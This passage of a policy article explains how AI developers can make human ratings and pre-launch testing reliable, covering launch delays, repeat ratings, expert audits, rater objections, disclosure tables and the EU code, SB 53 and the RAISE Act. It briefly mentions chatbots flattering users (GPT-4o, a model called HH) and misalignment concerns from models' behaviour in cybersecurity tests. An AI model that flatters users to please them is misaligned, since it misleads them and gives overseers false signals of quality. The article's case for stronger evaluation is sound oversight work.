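The argument against letting testers stop a launch is stronger if they can do so for any reason. If only 3 per cent of their objections were right, a week's delay would prevent less than $1 million of damage on average, under half its cost. A one-day check before the full week's review would help. Suppose experts read a sample of answers, at a cost of about $290,000 in lost sales, then dismiss 80 per cent of the false alarms and send 95 per cent of the real faults on to the full review. If one objection in ten is right, ten objections would then cost about $8.4 million instead of $20 million, and the reviews would still prevent $30.4 million of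 damage. The net benefit would rise from $12 million to $22 million.

The board can also discourage overcaution by counting both the faults evaluators missed and the delays they caused without finding a fault. If it counts only missed faults, evaluators will learn to block too much.

### Repeat ratings and expert audits

When a launch is close, a manager can cut repeat ratings without changing how the final score looks. A budget reserved for repeat ratings makes that harder, because the manager can't spend the money on anything else. Reserving a tenth of the evaluation lead's $100,000 would buy 2,000 repeat ratings at $5 each and barely widen the margin of error.

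Repeat ratings are especially useful when working conditions change. Suppose a vendor gives raters less time for each task, and the share of comparisons on which they make the same choice twice falls from 82 to 68 per cent. If their mistakes are random, their accuracy has fallen from about 90 to about 80 per cent. The company could then decide whether the faster ratings were still worth buying.

The company has to reserve both money and time in the schedule for these checks, because raters who see an item again too soon may remember their first answer. It should also choose the repeated items at random, since a team could otherwise repeat only the easy ones.

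Expert audits can catch mistakes that raters make consistently. If raters have wrongly approved 2 per cent of the answers, a random audit of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these mistakes and costs $3,000 at $20 an answer. If the mistakes occur in only one answer in 1,000, the audit needs about 3,000 answers for the same chance and costs $60,000. Planting known faults, as in a sentinel audit, is a cheaper way to find out whether raters catch such rare mistakes.

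An audit fails if the launch team picks the items, or if experts see the original rating and defer to it. Experts who hope for more work from the same team may also be lenient, as Gujarat's pollution auditors were, so someone outside the team should assign them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar check by outsiders, called a "confirmatory" assessment, which examines how a developer ran its own tests and may repeat some of them. An internal audit is faster than an external one and reveals fewer secrets, but the company can hide the result.

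### Objections from raters and testers

Letting raters skip tasks again would reduce the pressure to guess about cardiology or tax law. In the earlier example, where 200 of the 1,000 prompts needed a specialist, sending those 200 to experts would cost $4,000 and stop the worse version of Gemini from winning. The company would also have to pay raters for the time they spend working out that they can't judge an answer, because otherwise raters would lose money by admitting it.

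The company should track how many prompts raters skip and who rates them afterwards, so that the evaluation doesn't cover only easy prompts. It should also forbid vendors from counting skips against a rater, at least until the rater skips far more than colleagues who see similar tasks.

A right to dissent is for raters who understand the task but think the guideline gives the wrong result. A rater could still follow the guideline but tick a box that sends a comment to the developer, bypassing the team lead, the staffing firm and the vendor. A project with 10,000 raters might produce too many comments to answer individually, but if 40 raters object to the same rule in a week, the developer probably needs to look at it. Raters won't use the box if they expect to lose work for doing so.

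A company has few enough expert testers that it can answer each of their objections in writing. Each answer should include what the company checked, what it found and who decided to go ahead. In HH's case, "users preferred it in the A/B test" wouldn't have been an adequate answer, because the objection was that the model pleased users too much. Managers would have needed somebody to read a sample of HH's responses.

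NASA has a stricter procedure for engineering disputes. Under its project management rules, people who can't agree write a joint document listing the facts they agree on, each side's position and their recommendations, and send it to the next level of management. Both sides have to approve the document. At an AI company, the same rule would prevent a manager from reducing a serious warning to "some testers felt the tone was off".

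Written answers take hours rather than weeks. Lawyers may dislike them because internal warnings can end up in court, as in Florida's case against OpenAI, but a good answer can also help a company in court by showing that it took a warning seriously. The more likely problem is that managers will reply "noted, no action needed" to everything and testers will stop objecting.

### What a published evaluation should disclose

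Outsiders can't tell whether a company follows these rules unless it publishes some details of its evaluations. For example, the tutoring company could publish the following alongside its honesty score.

| Disclosure | Invented example | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number and expertise of raters | 20 secondary-school teachers, 20 answers each | Whether raters could judge the answers |
| Pay and time per item | $45 an hour, median of 6 minutes, no time limit | Whether raters had a reason to rush |
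| Agreement | 0.55 after correction for chance | How much the score depends on who rated |
| Exclusions | 2 teachers, who failed the planted items | Whether the company dropped inconvenient ratings |
| Who could block release | Head of evaluation, who reports to the board | Whether the score was a control |

Excluding raters can change whether a company makes a sale. Suppose the two excluded teachers' 40 ratings average 4.0 and the other 360 average 5.5. The score from all 400 ratings is 5.35, which is too low to sell to schools, but leaving out the two teachers raises it to 5.5, which is high enough. The exclusion may be fair, but readers need to know that the company set the rule before it saw the scores.

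A company that pays its evaluators little and gives them five minutes per task might be embarrassed to publish those figures. That possible embarrassment is a reason for developers to resist publishing the figures, and also a reason for customers to request them.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also disclose useful information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 opens with a dated list of corrections. Two days after publication, the company fixed its description of one result, relabelled several figures and credited an outside organisation's contribution to a test. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made the company less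 certain. The card also reports outside testing by METR, whose findings agreed with Anthropic's separate assessment. OpenAI's August card for GPT-5.6 disclosed the worse result on self-harm but not the size of the online experiment that had reassured the company.

These disclosures help readers judge a company's candour and its use of outside testers. They would be just as useful for human ratings. For instance, a correction list could record that the company excluded a rater after publication, or that an expert audit changed a score. But readers also need the details in the table to judge whether raters had enough time and knowledge to rate accurately.

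### The EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Three sets of rules now cover how the largest developers evaluate their models. Developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The other two are binding state laws with almost identical wording on evaluation: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act, whose final text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The strictest duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

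| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Rigorous tests before release, which may go ahead only if risks are acceptable | Publish a safety framework and summarise risk assessments at launch | Much the same, with the framework "in detail" |
| Staffing | Qualified teams with adequate staff and time | No standard | No standard |
| Outside review | Required, with two exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | Disclose how far outsiders were involved |
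| Human ratings | Blinding and reported agreement are examples of good practice | No standard | No standard |
| Status | AI Act duties enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The EU code includes versions of several measures described above. A developer must define what risk it will accept, and must finalize the document containing those criteria at least two weeks before release. But the code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 working days for most tests, so results may arrive before the criteria are final, which makes this requirement weaker than registering a trial. The code also describes a company structure that it presumes to be sufficient, in which the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. Under the code, companies should give evaluators enough money and staff, let people challenge decisions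 about risk, and not retaliate against those who report serious risks to the authorities.

A developer must also explain to the EU's AI Office how it decided to release a model and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also give the office at least five random samples from each relevant test. Five samples have only about a one in ten chance of revealing a fault that affects 2 per cent of answers, but the office can ask for more. Developers can skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

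The code comes closest to setting a standard for human ratings in its glossary. To show that an evaluation is sound, a developer can avoid bias among human annotators, "e.g. through blinding or reporting inter-annotator agreement". The code sets no minimum number of raters or level of agreement, and doesn't mention raters' pay.

All three sets of rules also focus mainly on disasters. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, serious crimes by an AI or loss of control. GPT-4o's flattery would not have qualified because it was spread over many separate conversations. The EU code is broader because it requires developers to consider public mental health when they list possible risks. But a risk counts only if it is specific to the most advanced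 capabilities, which may exclude flattery because fairly weak chatbots can flatter people too.

Enforcement differs just as much. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a secure tool for people working with AI developers to report possible violations. The wording seems broad enough to include raters hired through a vendor. The AI Office can also demand access to models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, half the cost of the week's delay in the earlier example. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that New York's attorney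 general has set up a unit to enforce the act and has encouraged AI workers to submit complaints.

Both states' laws require developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company that wrote "our head of evaluation can block a release" into its framework could face a penalty for ignoring that rule. This makes a voluntary promise much stronger, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to put fewer promises in the framework.

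Neither law requires an outside audit, although a California State Assembly committee's version of SB 53 would have required one every year from 2030. California has since created a voluntary scheme for approved auditors, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Varona reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) that in November the state also recommended safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. An Illinois law that takes effect at the start of 2027 does require independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

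Congress could still limit these state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including third-party auditing. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

A separate New York law may do more for ordinary human evaluation than any of these rules. From 1 June 2027, it will restrict sycophantic and emotionally manipulative chatbot responses to minors, The Paypers reports. A developer with young users in New York will then need to know how often its chatbot flatters them, and a tester who reports that a model seems too eager to please may have found a violation.
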